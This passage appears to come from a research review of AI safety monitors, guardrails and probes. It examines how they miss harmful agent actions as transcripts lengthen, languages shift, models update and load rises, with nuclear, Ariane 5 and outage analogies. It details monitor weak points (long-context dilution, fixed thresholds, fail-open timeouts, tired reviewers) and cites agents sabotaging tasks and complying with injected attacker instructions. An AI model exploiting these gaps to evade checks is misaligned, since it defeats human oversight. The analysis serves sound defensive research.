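Long transcripts can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They made pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether the agent had broken a rule, for example by paying the wrong person. They lengthened many of the transcripts with irrelevant searches of emails and files. Seven Claude models, the newest from the 4.5 generation, rated how suspicious each transcript was on a scale of 1 to 5.

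The researchers measured the suspicion gap, which is the mean score for harmful transcripts minus the mean for harmless ones. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors could rate harmless transcripts as more suspicious than harmful ones. Beyond 50,000, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost disappeared.

In both this experiment and *LongGuard*, monitors became worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. The results seem to contradict each other because most guardrails in *LongGuard* became more likely to pass safe text, but a monitor can get worse at telling cases apart in several ways. Suppose a monitor blocks any transcript that scores above 3. In short transcripts, harmful runs average 4, harmless ones average 2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor then misses 16% of harmful runs and blocks 16% of harmless ones.

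| Average scores in long transcripts | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Both 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Both 4 | 16% | 84% |

The suspicion gap is zero in every row. If both averages move to 3, misses and false alarms both rise. Changing the blocking threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other, because the scores no longer distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

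Most of the guardrails in *LongGuard* moved toward the first row, while the monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* moved toward the last. This may be because the tests used different material. Encyclopaedia extracts contain little that looks like an offence, but an agent's searches through private emails give a monitor plenty to misinterpret, especially if it has been told to look for suspicious behaviour. Yang and colleagues attribute the false suspicion to overload, and suggest that monitors treat behaviour as suspicious when they can't keep track of events.

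WildGuard made more errors of both kinds on the longest texts, missing nearly all the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 43% of the safe ones. Many of these errors were unreadable outputs, which Chen and colleagues counted as misses on unsafe text and false alarms on safe text. A working system would treat all unreadable outputs the same way, so they would cause only misses if it let the text through (fail-open) or only false alarms if it blocked the text (fail-closed).

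### What the remedies recover

If dilution is the main problem, splitting the text into short segments and checking each one separately should help. Chen and colleagues tested this, flagging the whole text if the guardrail flagged any segment. With segment lengths suited to each guardrail and text length, this raised F1, a combined measure of recall and precision, from 65% to 82% across six guardrails.

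Splitting causes more false alarms because each segment is another opportunity for one. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of segments and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless texts with 64 segments. Chen and colleagues measured these false alarm rates:

| Length of text | 64-word segments | 256-word segments | 512-word segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 22% | 14% | 14% |
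| 4,096 words | 44% | 28% | 22% |
| 32,768 words | 75% | 45% | 35% |

The rates could be higher in practice. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues removed every Wikipedia extract that any of several guardrails flagged as unsafe, and nobody filters an agent's transcript this way. An alternative that sharpens attention in the most relevant heads caused fewer false alarms, but it raised the combined measure only to 76% and requires access to the guardrail's internals.

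Splitting also removes context. Ronchetti gave kNNGuard longer reference examples for long prompts and had it read the model's internal state at every 256th token instead of only at the end. On long prompts with harmful content, its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.83, but its best result on answers to long source documents was only 0.61. A monitor can identify a hateful sentence from the sentence alone, but to check an answer it also needs the right part of the document. Similarly, a monitor that has to compare a deletion with what the developer said three hours earlier needs both the deletion and the earlier statement.

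Yang and colleagues tried to preserve that context in condensed form. One model reads the whole transcript and writes a neutral ledger of relevant facts, and another judges only the ledger. The suspicion gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens. However, the researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from the more specific instructions. The neutral wording also made some harmful patterns look less suspicious to the judge, and the weakest model gained little on complex cases.

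*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also reports that monitors often do better with less information, and proposes having one monitor extract relevant excerpts before the evaluation. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), organising a transcript around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it generally helped monitors, though they sometimes found better evidence but understood the decision less well. Something still has to read the whole transcript in any such design, and if the extracting model overlooks a dangerous action, the judge won't see it.

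Martin and Roger tested several remedies that leave the transcript whole. In one, they ran the monitor at intervals, each time on everything up to that point, so that a dangerous action was more likely to be near the end of what the monitor read. More frequent checks caught more of these actions, but the amount of text the monitor has to read grows quickly. Checking an 800,000-token session every 100,000 tokens means reading 3.6 million tokens in total, unless the monitor can reuse its earlier processing. Each check can also raise a false alarm.

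Inserting a reminder after every tool call helped monitors find the obvious actions, but not the subtle ones with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. More reasoning usually helped, though GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front. Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget when given one.

Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on examples of the task. After training on 65,000-token transcripts with planted actions, it did much better on a very similar test but not significantly better on padded MonitorBench transcripts. Training on artificial business logs produced small gains on the similar test and worse results on MonitorBench. Neither set of examples taught the model a skill that carried over to subtler cases, though better training may still help.

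Some remedies shorten what the agent has to read. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models keep track of budgets, inventories and similar records over 100 turns. When the models had the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even though difficulty stayed constant. When they received only the latest request and a correct summary of the current state, their accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. The summary came from a program that always had the right answer, so these figures show what a perfect summary could achieve. If an agent and a monitor both relied on an imperfect summary, they could share its mistakes.

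### The missing joint measurement

No published study appears to measure both an agent's misbehaviour and its monitor's miss rate on the same runs as those runs grow longer. Şenol's experiment comes closest. Şenol tracked accuracy and warning signs that a system can calculate without knowing the right answer, such as whether repeated answers agree and whether a model contradicts itself. These signs deteriorated far less than accuracy did, and repeated replies even became more similar. None gave a reliable early warning across models.

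But they are statistical measures, not monitors that look for misbehaviour. The models were also small or old by late-2026 standards, and the measures based on repeated answers were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. With a single 100-turn conversation, Şenol's alarms could detect only very large drops.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the research organisation METR, scores the agent and the monitor on the same runs. It records whether the agent completes a side task and the monitor's assessment of the run. But it orders the side tasks by how long they take a person, from about ten seconds to two hours. A two-hour task may leave a short transcript, so this scale can't replace one based on transcript length.

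Tests of monitors often leave out the longest transcripts. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (November 2026) compares monitors on tests that exclude every transcript over 28,000 tokens. This removed 650 of the 1,500 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for detecting sabotage by agents. No one seems to have repeated Martin and Roger's 800,000-token comparison on the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens when working as an agent, but it may not be as good at finding one dangerous action in another agent's transcript.

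Multiplying an agent's failure rate at some length in one study by a monitor's miss rate at that length in another isn't a reliable way to fill the gap, partly because length means different things in the two studies. Hadeliya and colleagues mostly added random tokens after a task, while Martin and Roger added harmless coding work around an action. Since the type and position of padding change the results, 200,000 tokens in one study isn't the same condition as 200,000 tokens in the other.

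The studies also measure the wrong rates for this purpose. A refusal rate measures how an agent responds to harmful requests, not how often it causes harm during ordinary work. The monitor tests used planted actions, so they don't give a conditional miss rate.

Even averages from the same sessions would not be enough to determine how often the agent and monitor fail together. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of sessions of a certain length and its monitor misses half of the planted actions in those sessions, multiplying the two rates gives 5%. But the true rate of joint failure would be 1% if the agent's misbehavior was so obvious that the monitor caught 90% of it, and 9% if the same sessions also confused the monitor so that it missed 90%.

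## Controlled tests under distribution shift

A long transcript can consist entirely of familiar material. Distribution shift brings unfamiliar material, which can weaken a model and its monitor together by three routes:

- Both may have learned from similar data and so have the same gaps.
- The monitor may be a probe that reads the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing an input). Unfamiliar input can change those activations in ways the probe has never met.
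- The monitor may be a detector of unfamiliar inputs that relies on the model's own learned features. If the model mistakes a strange input for an ordinary one, the detector may do the same.

An update to the monitored model can also act as a distribution shift. Even if users keep making the same requests, the monitor now faces a different mix of failures.

### Languages with little training data

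Developers train guardrails mostly on English text, so translating a request moves it away from the training data while keeping its meaning roughly constant. In *AfriGuard* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues used a language model to write harmful and harmless requests set in seven African countries, then translated them into ten African languages. Native speakers checked the translations and labels. Nearly half of the guardrails had F1 scores of 53% or less in these languages, about as good as random guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guardrails tended to flag harmless ones. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another test in African languages, also found that guardrails did best in English.

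Chat models also scored worse in the African languages. A language-model judge rated how safely ten of them answered, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76 in English to 32 in the African languages, Gemma 4 31B fell from 88 to 69, and GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed, from 99 to 97. These drops overstate the increase in harm, because many answers to harmful requests were too incoherent or irrelevant to help anyone, and the judge didn't count those as safe.

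Azime and colleagues gave the guardrails and the chat models requests from the same collection but reported their averages separately. The results therefore don't show how often a guardrail missed a request that a model also mishandled.

AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages, was tested both at classifying requests and at answering them. It was the best open model at classification, with an average F1 score of 90.6%, but its answers scored 55 for safety in African languages, compared with 77 in English. Part of the reason may be that classifying a request takes only one word, while answering it takes fluent paragraphs. A model can recognise a harmful request that it would answer unsafely, so a monitor from the same model family as its agent may still be useful.

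More suitable training data also helped. Azime and colleagues trained a guardrail with 270 million parameters on African material, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. The test requests came from the same process as much of the training data, so the guardrail may do less well on requests from real users.

Some judges did not always give a verdict, which is dangerous in a fail-open system. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no verdict on 5% of the unsafe cases in English and 36% in African languages. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 63% and 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always gave a verdict.

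### A joint count in Japanese

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, did measure both sides on the same cases. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies tested two open models in ten languages. A language-model judge and human annotators then assessed the same responses. The Japanese results include full counts for 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property:

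| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, responses that the judge passed | 40 | 19 |
| Conditional miss rate | 49% | 63% |
| Joint failures as a share of all responses | 10% | 5% |

The judge agreed with people on 90% of Model 1's responses and 95% of Model 2's, but it missed about half or more of the bad ones. Agreement was high because most responses were harmless and the judge never rejected one that people accepted. Its 97% agreement in French, where the models were about as safe as in English, is therefore weak evidence about its miss rate.

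Vij and colleagues didn't publish the same counts for English, so it isn't clear how much of the Japanese miss rate comes from the language. The judge's most common mistake was passing responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and this happened in English too. The Japanese annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it and hidden some misses.

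The Farsi results are better evidence that a shift can affect both the model and the judge. In 21 cases, a model's English answer was acceptable but its Farsi answer wasn't, usually because the Farsi answer was mostly safe but included an unsafe detail. When asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, a model advised contacting the authorities in its English answer but advised talking to the neighbour in its Farsi one. The judge overlooked such details and passed the answers.

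### Models that are less safe in English

A shift away from English doesn't weaken every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful requests in ten languages. Most of the configurations were the same few models under different sampling settings. Twenty-two configurations, including all 16 of Grok, gave unsafe responses most often in English. Grok responded unsafely to 22% of the requests in English but only 12% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer only because it hadn't understood the requests, but incomprehension accounted for about 2% of its responses.

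An English-trained guardrail might work well for a model that is most dangerous in English, since the guardrail would be most reliable in that language. That would be a case of negative covariance, but the study didn't test any guardrails.

The paper compared its judge, GPT-5.2, with two people on 300 responses across the ten languages. They agreed on 93% to 97% of the responses, and agreement remained high after correcting for chance. The judge seems to have held up across languages, although the published agreement rates don't include a conditional miss rate.

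### When a probe can see what the model ignores

Whether a probe fails along with the model depends on where the model goes wrong. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the model's activations may barely encode that a request is harmful, which leaves a probe little to detect. In the second, the activations encode the harm but don't trigger a refusal, so a probe could still catch the request.

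*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found evidence of the second kind. Models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, but the same models' activations in those languages still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

However, the signal was weaker in those languages, so a probe with a fixed alarm threshold could miss harmful requests. Suppose harmful requests score about 10 in English, harmless ones score about 0, and the probe raises an alarm above 5. If harmful requests in another language score only 4, the probe can still rank them above harmless ones, but it won't raise an alarm.

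Probes can also learn patterns that just happen to accompany harm in their training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious inputs. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like their training data but 15 to 99 percentage points lower on other datasets. The tests covered only the probes, not how the models would have responded.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

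Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes discussed here on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on very long prompts. For comparison, they also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the text.

| Monitor | Misses, short prompts | Misses, several turns | Misses, very long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
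|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short attack in a very long prompt barely changes the average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It had the same training data as the linear probe but missed only 3% of attacks in very long prompts. Most of the failure on long prompts therefore came from how the simpler probes combined information across tokens, and Gemini's activations still contained the signal.

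The selected probe missed three times as many attacks that emerged gradually over a conversation as attacks in short prompts, even though its training had included similar conversations. A more sensitive variant of the linear probe missed only 5% of the gradual attacks but raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues measured only the monitors in this comparison, and Gemini might have refused some of the requests that the probes missed.

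A probe may also face a kind of misbehaviour it wasn't built for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 if the best probe for each kind were chosen with hindsight. A developer can't count on the larger gain without knowing in advance how the model will deceive.

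### Ordinary work that swamps a probe

An agent's activations change even during harmless work, as it moves from a user's request to a file and then to a search result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured how this affects a monitor, using six open models. After each step, the monitor calculated how far the agent's internal state had moved in an unsafe direction since the start:

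Running score = (current state − starting state) · u

Here u is the average change per step in harmful runs minus the average change per step in harmless ones. Because of the dot product, only movement along u affects the score. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

In one benchmark, attackers' instructions appeared in about a quarter of the steps of otherwise ordinary runs. The monitor caught only 7% to 40% of these runs, depending on the model. Harmless steps also moved the state along u, and their combined effect over a run could outweigh the attack's. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, all of the monitor's alarms came before the first malicious instruction.

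Wang and colleagues then removed from u the average direction of harmless change and the main ways harmless steps differ from one another. These differences mostly reflected ordinary tool use, such as the contrast between a user's message and a tool's output. The corrected monitor caught 60% to 85% of the harmful runs and raised no false alarms. The correction depends on the harmless runs used to calculate it, so some of the problem might return if an agent starts using very different tools.

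This study measured the monitor and the agents on the same runs. Without any defence, the agents complied with the attack in 97% of runs on average, if any final answer other than a refusal counts as compliance. Most of the runs that the corrected monitor missed would therefore have been joint failures.

### Detectors that share the model's features

Designers of image classifiers, such as the ones in driverless cars, have long used monitors to catch unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) write in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* that even high accuracy doesn't guarantee a classifier won't fail in operation. A monitor can read the classifier's input, its output or the features in its intermediate layers. One common design compares the features of a new image with those of the training images and raises an alarm if they are far apart.

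The same detector can be good at catching some of the classifier's errors and miss others. Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise lorries by their wheels and cabs, and the car meets one lying on its side. If the pale roof produces features unlike anything in the training data, the classifier may be wrong, but the detector will raise an alarm. If the roof produces the features of an empty road, the classifier will report an empty road and the detector will raise no alarm.

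A test that only measures how often the detector flags unfamiliar images can hide how often it misses the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 unfamiliar images wrong. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000, so its overall miss rate is 10%. But if the 100 images it passes include 40 of the classifier's errors, its conditional miss rate, the share of those errors it misses, is 40%.

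*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measures that avoid this mistake by scoring the classifier and its monitor together. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than with the classifier alone, and residual hazard is the danger that remains. In the example, the monitor catches 60 errors and misses 40. A third measure, availability cost, would reflect the 840 alarms on images the classifier had labelled correctly.

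A separately trained monitor may still share the classifier's input, even if it doesn't share its features. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it guards and predicts the risk of relying on that component's output. With this design, a dirty lens could cause errors in both the component and its monitor.

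### When developers update the monitored model

How well a monitor works depends on the system it watches, even if the monitor has its own sensor and uses no machine learning. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A neural network drove the car, while a conventional program used laser measurements to detect obstacles and apply the emergency brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios with varying traffic.

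They first recorded each drive without the monitor. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so that an earlier false alarm couldn't slow the car and accidentally prevent the crash. Because both systems faced the same cases, they could calculate a conditional miss rate for each version of the driver.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
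|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Crashes the monitor failed to prevent | 24% | 43% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes the monitor failed to prevent | 25% | 40% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles on the road, further training of the driver reduced its crashes without the monitor by 26% but increased its crashes with the same, unchanged monitor by 18%. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have underestimated the new crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

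A monitor's miss rate can rise even as the car becomes safer. Suppose a driver creates 100 hazards, and the monitor stops 90% of the 80 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones. It misses 24 in all, or 24%. If training removes 60 of the easy hazards, the monitor misses only 18, but these are 45% of the 40 that remain.

For the monitored car to become more dangerous, some hard hazards must also become more frequent. If their number rose from 20 to 28 in the example, the monitor would miss about 24.4 hazards, slightly more than before training. The fifth version of the driver must have similarly avoided many crashes that the monitor would have prevented, while causing more crashes that the monitor would not have prevented.

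Updates don't always have this effect. Between the first and second versions, crashes without the monitor fell by almost half in normal traffic, while the monitor's miss rate stayed at 24%. The fifth version was also safer than the first, with or without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their driver still crashed every few kilometres, and the test design left out crashes that a false alarm might cause.

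The Japanese results for language models show a similar pattern. Model 2 gave fewer unacceptable responses than Model 1, but the judge missed a larger share of them (19 of 30, compared with 40 of 81). That difference could be due to chance, and the comparison is between two different models, not two versions of one. Model 2 still had the lower rate of joint failure, because the drop in unacceptable responses outweighed the judge's higher miss rate.

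Updating a model changes the activations a probe reads as well as the failures it has to catch. Wang and colleagues had to calculate a separate unsafe direction for each model because the models' internal states differ in size. If a developer replaces an agent's model with one whose internal states are a different size, the old probe won't run, and somebody will notice. A probe failure is easier to miss after further training of the same model, because the old probe will still run and produce scores even if they no longer track harm.

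## Records from systems in operation, and the effect of load

Records from working systems cover both the stresses that researchers think to apply in controlled tests and the ones nobody planned for. The nuclear industry's records are a good place to start because it has counted joint failures of redundant equipment for decades.

### How nuclear regulators count common-cause failures

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database for the NRC of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants, with events going back to 1980. Its analysts search the failure reports that plants file for events that fit the NRC's definition, including those in which components degraded without failing. They leave out failures caused by other equipment, such as two pumps stopping because their shared power supply failed, since analysts model that kind of dependence separately.

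Many events are hard to classify because the components were degraded rather than broken, or failed some time apart. Analysts spread such an event over several possible outcomes. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives an example in which three degraded components count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

The database also holds counts of components that failed alone. Analysts need both counts to estimate beta, the share of failures that come from a common cause. Ma and Kvarfordt used data from 2006 to 2020 to estimate it for many kinds of equipment:

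| Equipment and type of failure | Beta for a pair |
|---|---|
| Cooling-water intake screens, blocked in extreme conditions | 15% |
| Service-water strainers, blocked by environmental causes | 8.5% |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps, failure to start | 3.7% |
| All motor-driven pumps, failure to start | 1.1% |

The figure for intake screens is about 14 times that for motor-driven pumps in general. That makes sense because a storm that fills the intake with debris reaches both screens at once, while most faults that stop a pump from starting affect only that pump.

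The 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020 most often began with a design fault, which here includes errors in manufacturing and installation. Human error was the second most common cause. Only 69 events were complete, meaning every component in the group failed fully and at about the same time. Among those, environmental causes such as debris, heat and smoke were slightly more common than human error or design faults.

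In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each kind of cause is to disable both components of a pair. When a motor-driven pump fails to start for an environmental reason, the chance that its partner fails too is 3.5%. The chance is 1.9% for human error, 1.5% for a design fault and 1.1% across all causes.

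An environmental cause resembles a common-mode stressor, and a design fault resembles a weakness that two AI systems inherit from a shared lineage. In the nuclear data, both are more likely than the average cause to disable both members of a pair. But the values are for pumps, valves and screens, and they vary too much even across that equipment to serve as an estimate for an AI monitor. The NRC did not ask the laboratory until 2024 to explore whether operating data could support similar estimates for digital control systems.

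### The fire at Browns Ferry

One of the best-known common-cause failures happened too early to be in the database. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole where cables passed through a wall into a reactor building. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), they used a candle flame to check a temporary seal for air leaks, and the seal caught fire. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the workers' side of the wall, so the draught drew the fire through the hole.

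The workers tried to put out the flames they could see, which never spread more than a few feet from the hole. They didn't realise the fire was growing on the other side of the wall. By the time anyone noticed, it had badly damaged cables that controlled two of the plant's reactors.

The fire began in a room directly below the two reactors' shared control room. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that it damaged power and control cables for the safety systems and their backups. All the emergency core cooling systems for Unit 1 stopped working, as did most of those for Unit 2. An inspector could have tested every emergency pump that morning and missed the weakness they shared, which was in the cables.

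The operators improvised by opening relief valves to lower the pressure in Unit 1, then supplying water with a condensate booster pump and the control rod drive pumps. None of these pumps belonged to the emergency cooling systems. Both reactors shut down safely, but the plant's recovery took 18 months and cost several hundred million dollars, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Regulators knew before the 1975 Browns Ferry fire that redundant circuits could share a route. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists guidance on the physical independence of electrical systems from February 1974, thirteen months before the fire. But Browns Ferry had received its construction permit in 1966, before this guidance existed. In the official review, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976)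 remarked that many things seemed evident only after the fire.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's movement and orientation. One was active and the other was on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. Both units ran the same program, whereas the backups at Browns Ferry were in the same place.

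According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, the rocket's standby unit failed about 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began. A number was too large for the 16-bit format the unit was converting it to, and the software detected the error and shut the unit down. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the rocket broke up.

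The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never caused this failure. The number that overflowed depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5. This distribution shift triggered the inherited fault, and a second copy of the software gave no protection. The calculation served only to align the unit before launch, but engineers had kept it running after lift-off because Ariane 4 had once needed it to.

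Concern about load also contributed. The engineers wanted to keep the unit's computer at or below 80% of its capacity, so they didn't protect every conversion against an overflow. They identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that overflowed, because they believed those variables had physical limits or a large safety margin. Nobody appears to have checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory.

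The units were designed to shut down in response to errors. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, and switching off a broken unit makes sense if its backup is healthy. But this fault was in software that both units ran, so both shut down even though their hardware still worked.

The inquiry found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem. The team had run many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the real units. They considered the units already qualified, partly because of their record on Ariane 4. Ariane 4 had flown successfully many times, but the variable could not have reached its limit on any of those flights.

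### How a queue overwhelms a monitor

The Ariane engineers had a good reason to leave spare capacity, because delays grow very quickly as a computer approaches its limit. The same is true of an AI monitor. Suppose that a monitor can complete an average of 100 checks per second, handles them in order and must return each verdict within 150 milliseconds. Requests arrive at random, and some checks take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, with λ requests arriving per second, the share of checks that overrun the limit is:

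Share that overrun = e^(−(100 − λ) × 0.15)

| Requests per second | Average time per check | Checks that overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 0.06% |
| 80 | 50 ms | 5% |
| 90 | 100 ms | 22% |
| 95 | 200 ms | 47% |
| 99 | 1,000 ms | 86% |

An average check takes the monitor only about 10 milliseconds of work, but at 95 requests per second a typical check spends 95% of its time waiting. A short burst of requests creates a backlog, which the monitor can clear at about 20 checks per second when the load is 80 requests per second, but at only five per second when the load is 95. Raising the load by 19% therefore makes overruns more than nine times as common.

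Average load is a poor guide to the risk that a monitor's checks will overrun. If the monitor receives 65 requests per second for half the day and 95 for the other half, the average is 80, but about 28% of its checks will overrun, compared with 5% at a steady 80.

The figures also depend on what the monitor does with a check that has run out of time. Those in the table are for a monitor that finishes the check anyway, which delays everything behind it. If the monitor instead drops any unfinished check at 150 milliseconds, overruns fall to about 1% at 80 requests per second and 4% at 95. Even at 120, which is beyond its capacity, it would fail to finish only about 17%. A monitor that kept working on expired checks at that rate would fall further behind until almost every verdict came too late. If agents automatically resend requests after a timeout, each overrun also adds to the load.

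### What happens to the unfinished checks

A fail-open system lets an action go ahead if the monitor gives no verdict in time, and a fail-closed system holds it. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that the monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions it finishes checking. Ignoring ordinary false alarms, the monitor in the table would produce these hourly results:

| | 80 requests per second | 95 requests per second |
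|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 288 | 342 |
| Harmful actions let through, fail-open | 42 | 180 |
| Harmful actions let through, fail-closed | 27 | 18 |
| Harmless actions held, fail-closed | 14,300 | 161,400 |

With a fail-open design, the number of harmful actions that get through more than quadruples, although the monitor's judgement hasn't changed. A test of its accuracy would still show a miss rate of 10%, but the miss rate in operation would be 53%.

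A fail-closed design lets fewer harmful actions through at the higher load, but only because it holds nearly half of all actions. Few companies would tolerate that for long. The obvious choice is to send the held actions to people for review, so that they can release the harmless ones.

People don't review long runs of requests well. At ten seconds per request, it would take about 450 reviewers to keep up with the actions held under a load of 95 requests per second. Each reviewer would have seen 50 requests after a little over eight minutes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, those who had already seen at least 50 requests blocked only about 5% of plainly dangerous commands.

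If the reviewers here did no better, they would release about 153 of the 162 harmful actions that the system had held. Together with the 18 that the monitor missed, about 172 harmful actions an hour would get through, compared with 180 under the fail-open design. A system designed to fail closed can therefore let through almost as many harmful actions as a fail-open one when tired people review the overflow.

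The comparison is limited because Anthropic's experiment measured the effect of repetition more than that of time pressure. Professional reviewers might do better, or they might do worse when facing a growing queue. An overloaded server also makes its users wait, whereas an overloaded reviewer can keep up by giving each request less thought, so the log may show no delays.

So far, load has weakened only the monitor. It becomes a common-mode stressor if the agent also behaves worse in busy periods, for example because its tools time out and it tries something riskier. If the agent attempted three times as many harmful actions at 95 requests per second, the fail-open design would let through about 540 an hour instead of 180. Agents can also create the load themselves, since an agent that repeats failed commands sends more requests to the monitor.

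### When a monitoring tool takes down the service

On 11 December 2024, a tool meant to improve reliability took down all of OpenAI's services. OpenAI runs its models on clusters of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a control plane handles administration, and a separate data plane does work such as running the models. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the tool was a new service that collected detailed measurements from the control planes. Its settings caused every machine in a cluster to send resource-intensive requests to that cluster's control plane.

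Each request took more work to handle in a larger cluster, and more machines sent requests, so a cluster ten times as large would face roughly a hundred times the load. The engineers had tried the new service on a test cluster without trouble, but the problem appeared only above a certain size. They had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

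The models could in principle keep running without the control plane, but OpenAI's services relied on it to look up one another's network addresses. For about 20 minutes, stored copies of those addresses hid the problem, and the rollout continued. Services then began to fail as the copies expired.

OpenAI's alerts notified engineers at 3:13 pm, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and the engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They needed to remove the new service through the control plane, but it was too overloaded to respond. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

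This was a failure of ordinary software monitoring, not of a model that checks another model's behaviour. It is still relevant because a model used as a monitor also needs a working way to act on its verdict. Suppose a monitor correctly flags an agent that is flooding a company's servers with requests. If the command to stop the agent has to pass through the same servers, the agent may carry on for an hour after the alarm. This wouldn't count as a miss, so even a conditional miss rate of zero would not rule it out.

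The 20 minutes when address records were expiring were potentially more dangerous than the full outage, because a fail-open monitor could have lost contact with an agent that was still running. OpenAI reported no such case.

### Faults that lower quality without stopping the service

A drop in output quality can be harder to notice than an outage. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints first looked like normal variation in performance, but the company eventually traced them to three faults in the systems that serve the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into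 some outputs, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

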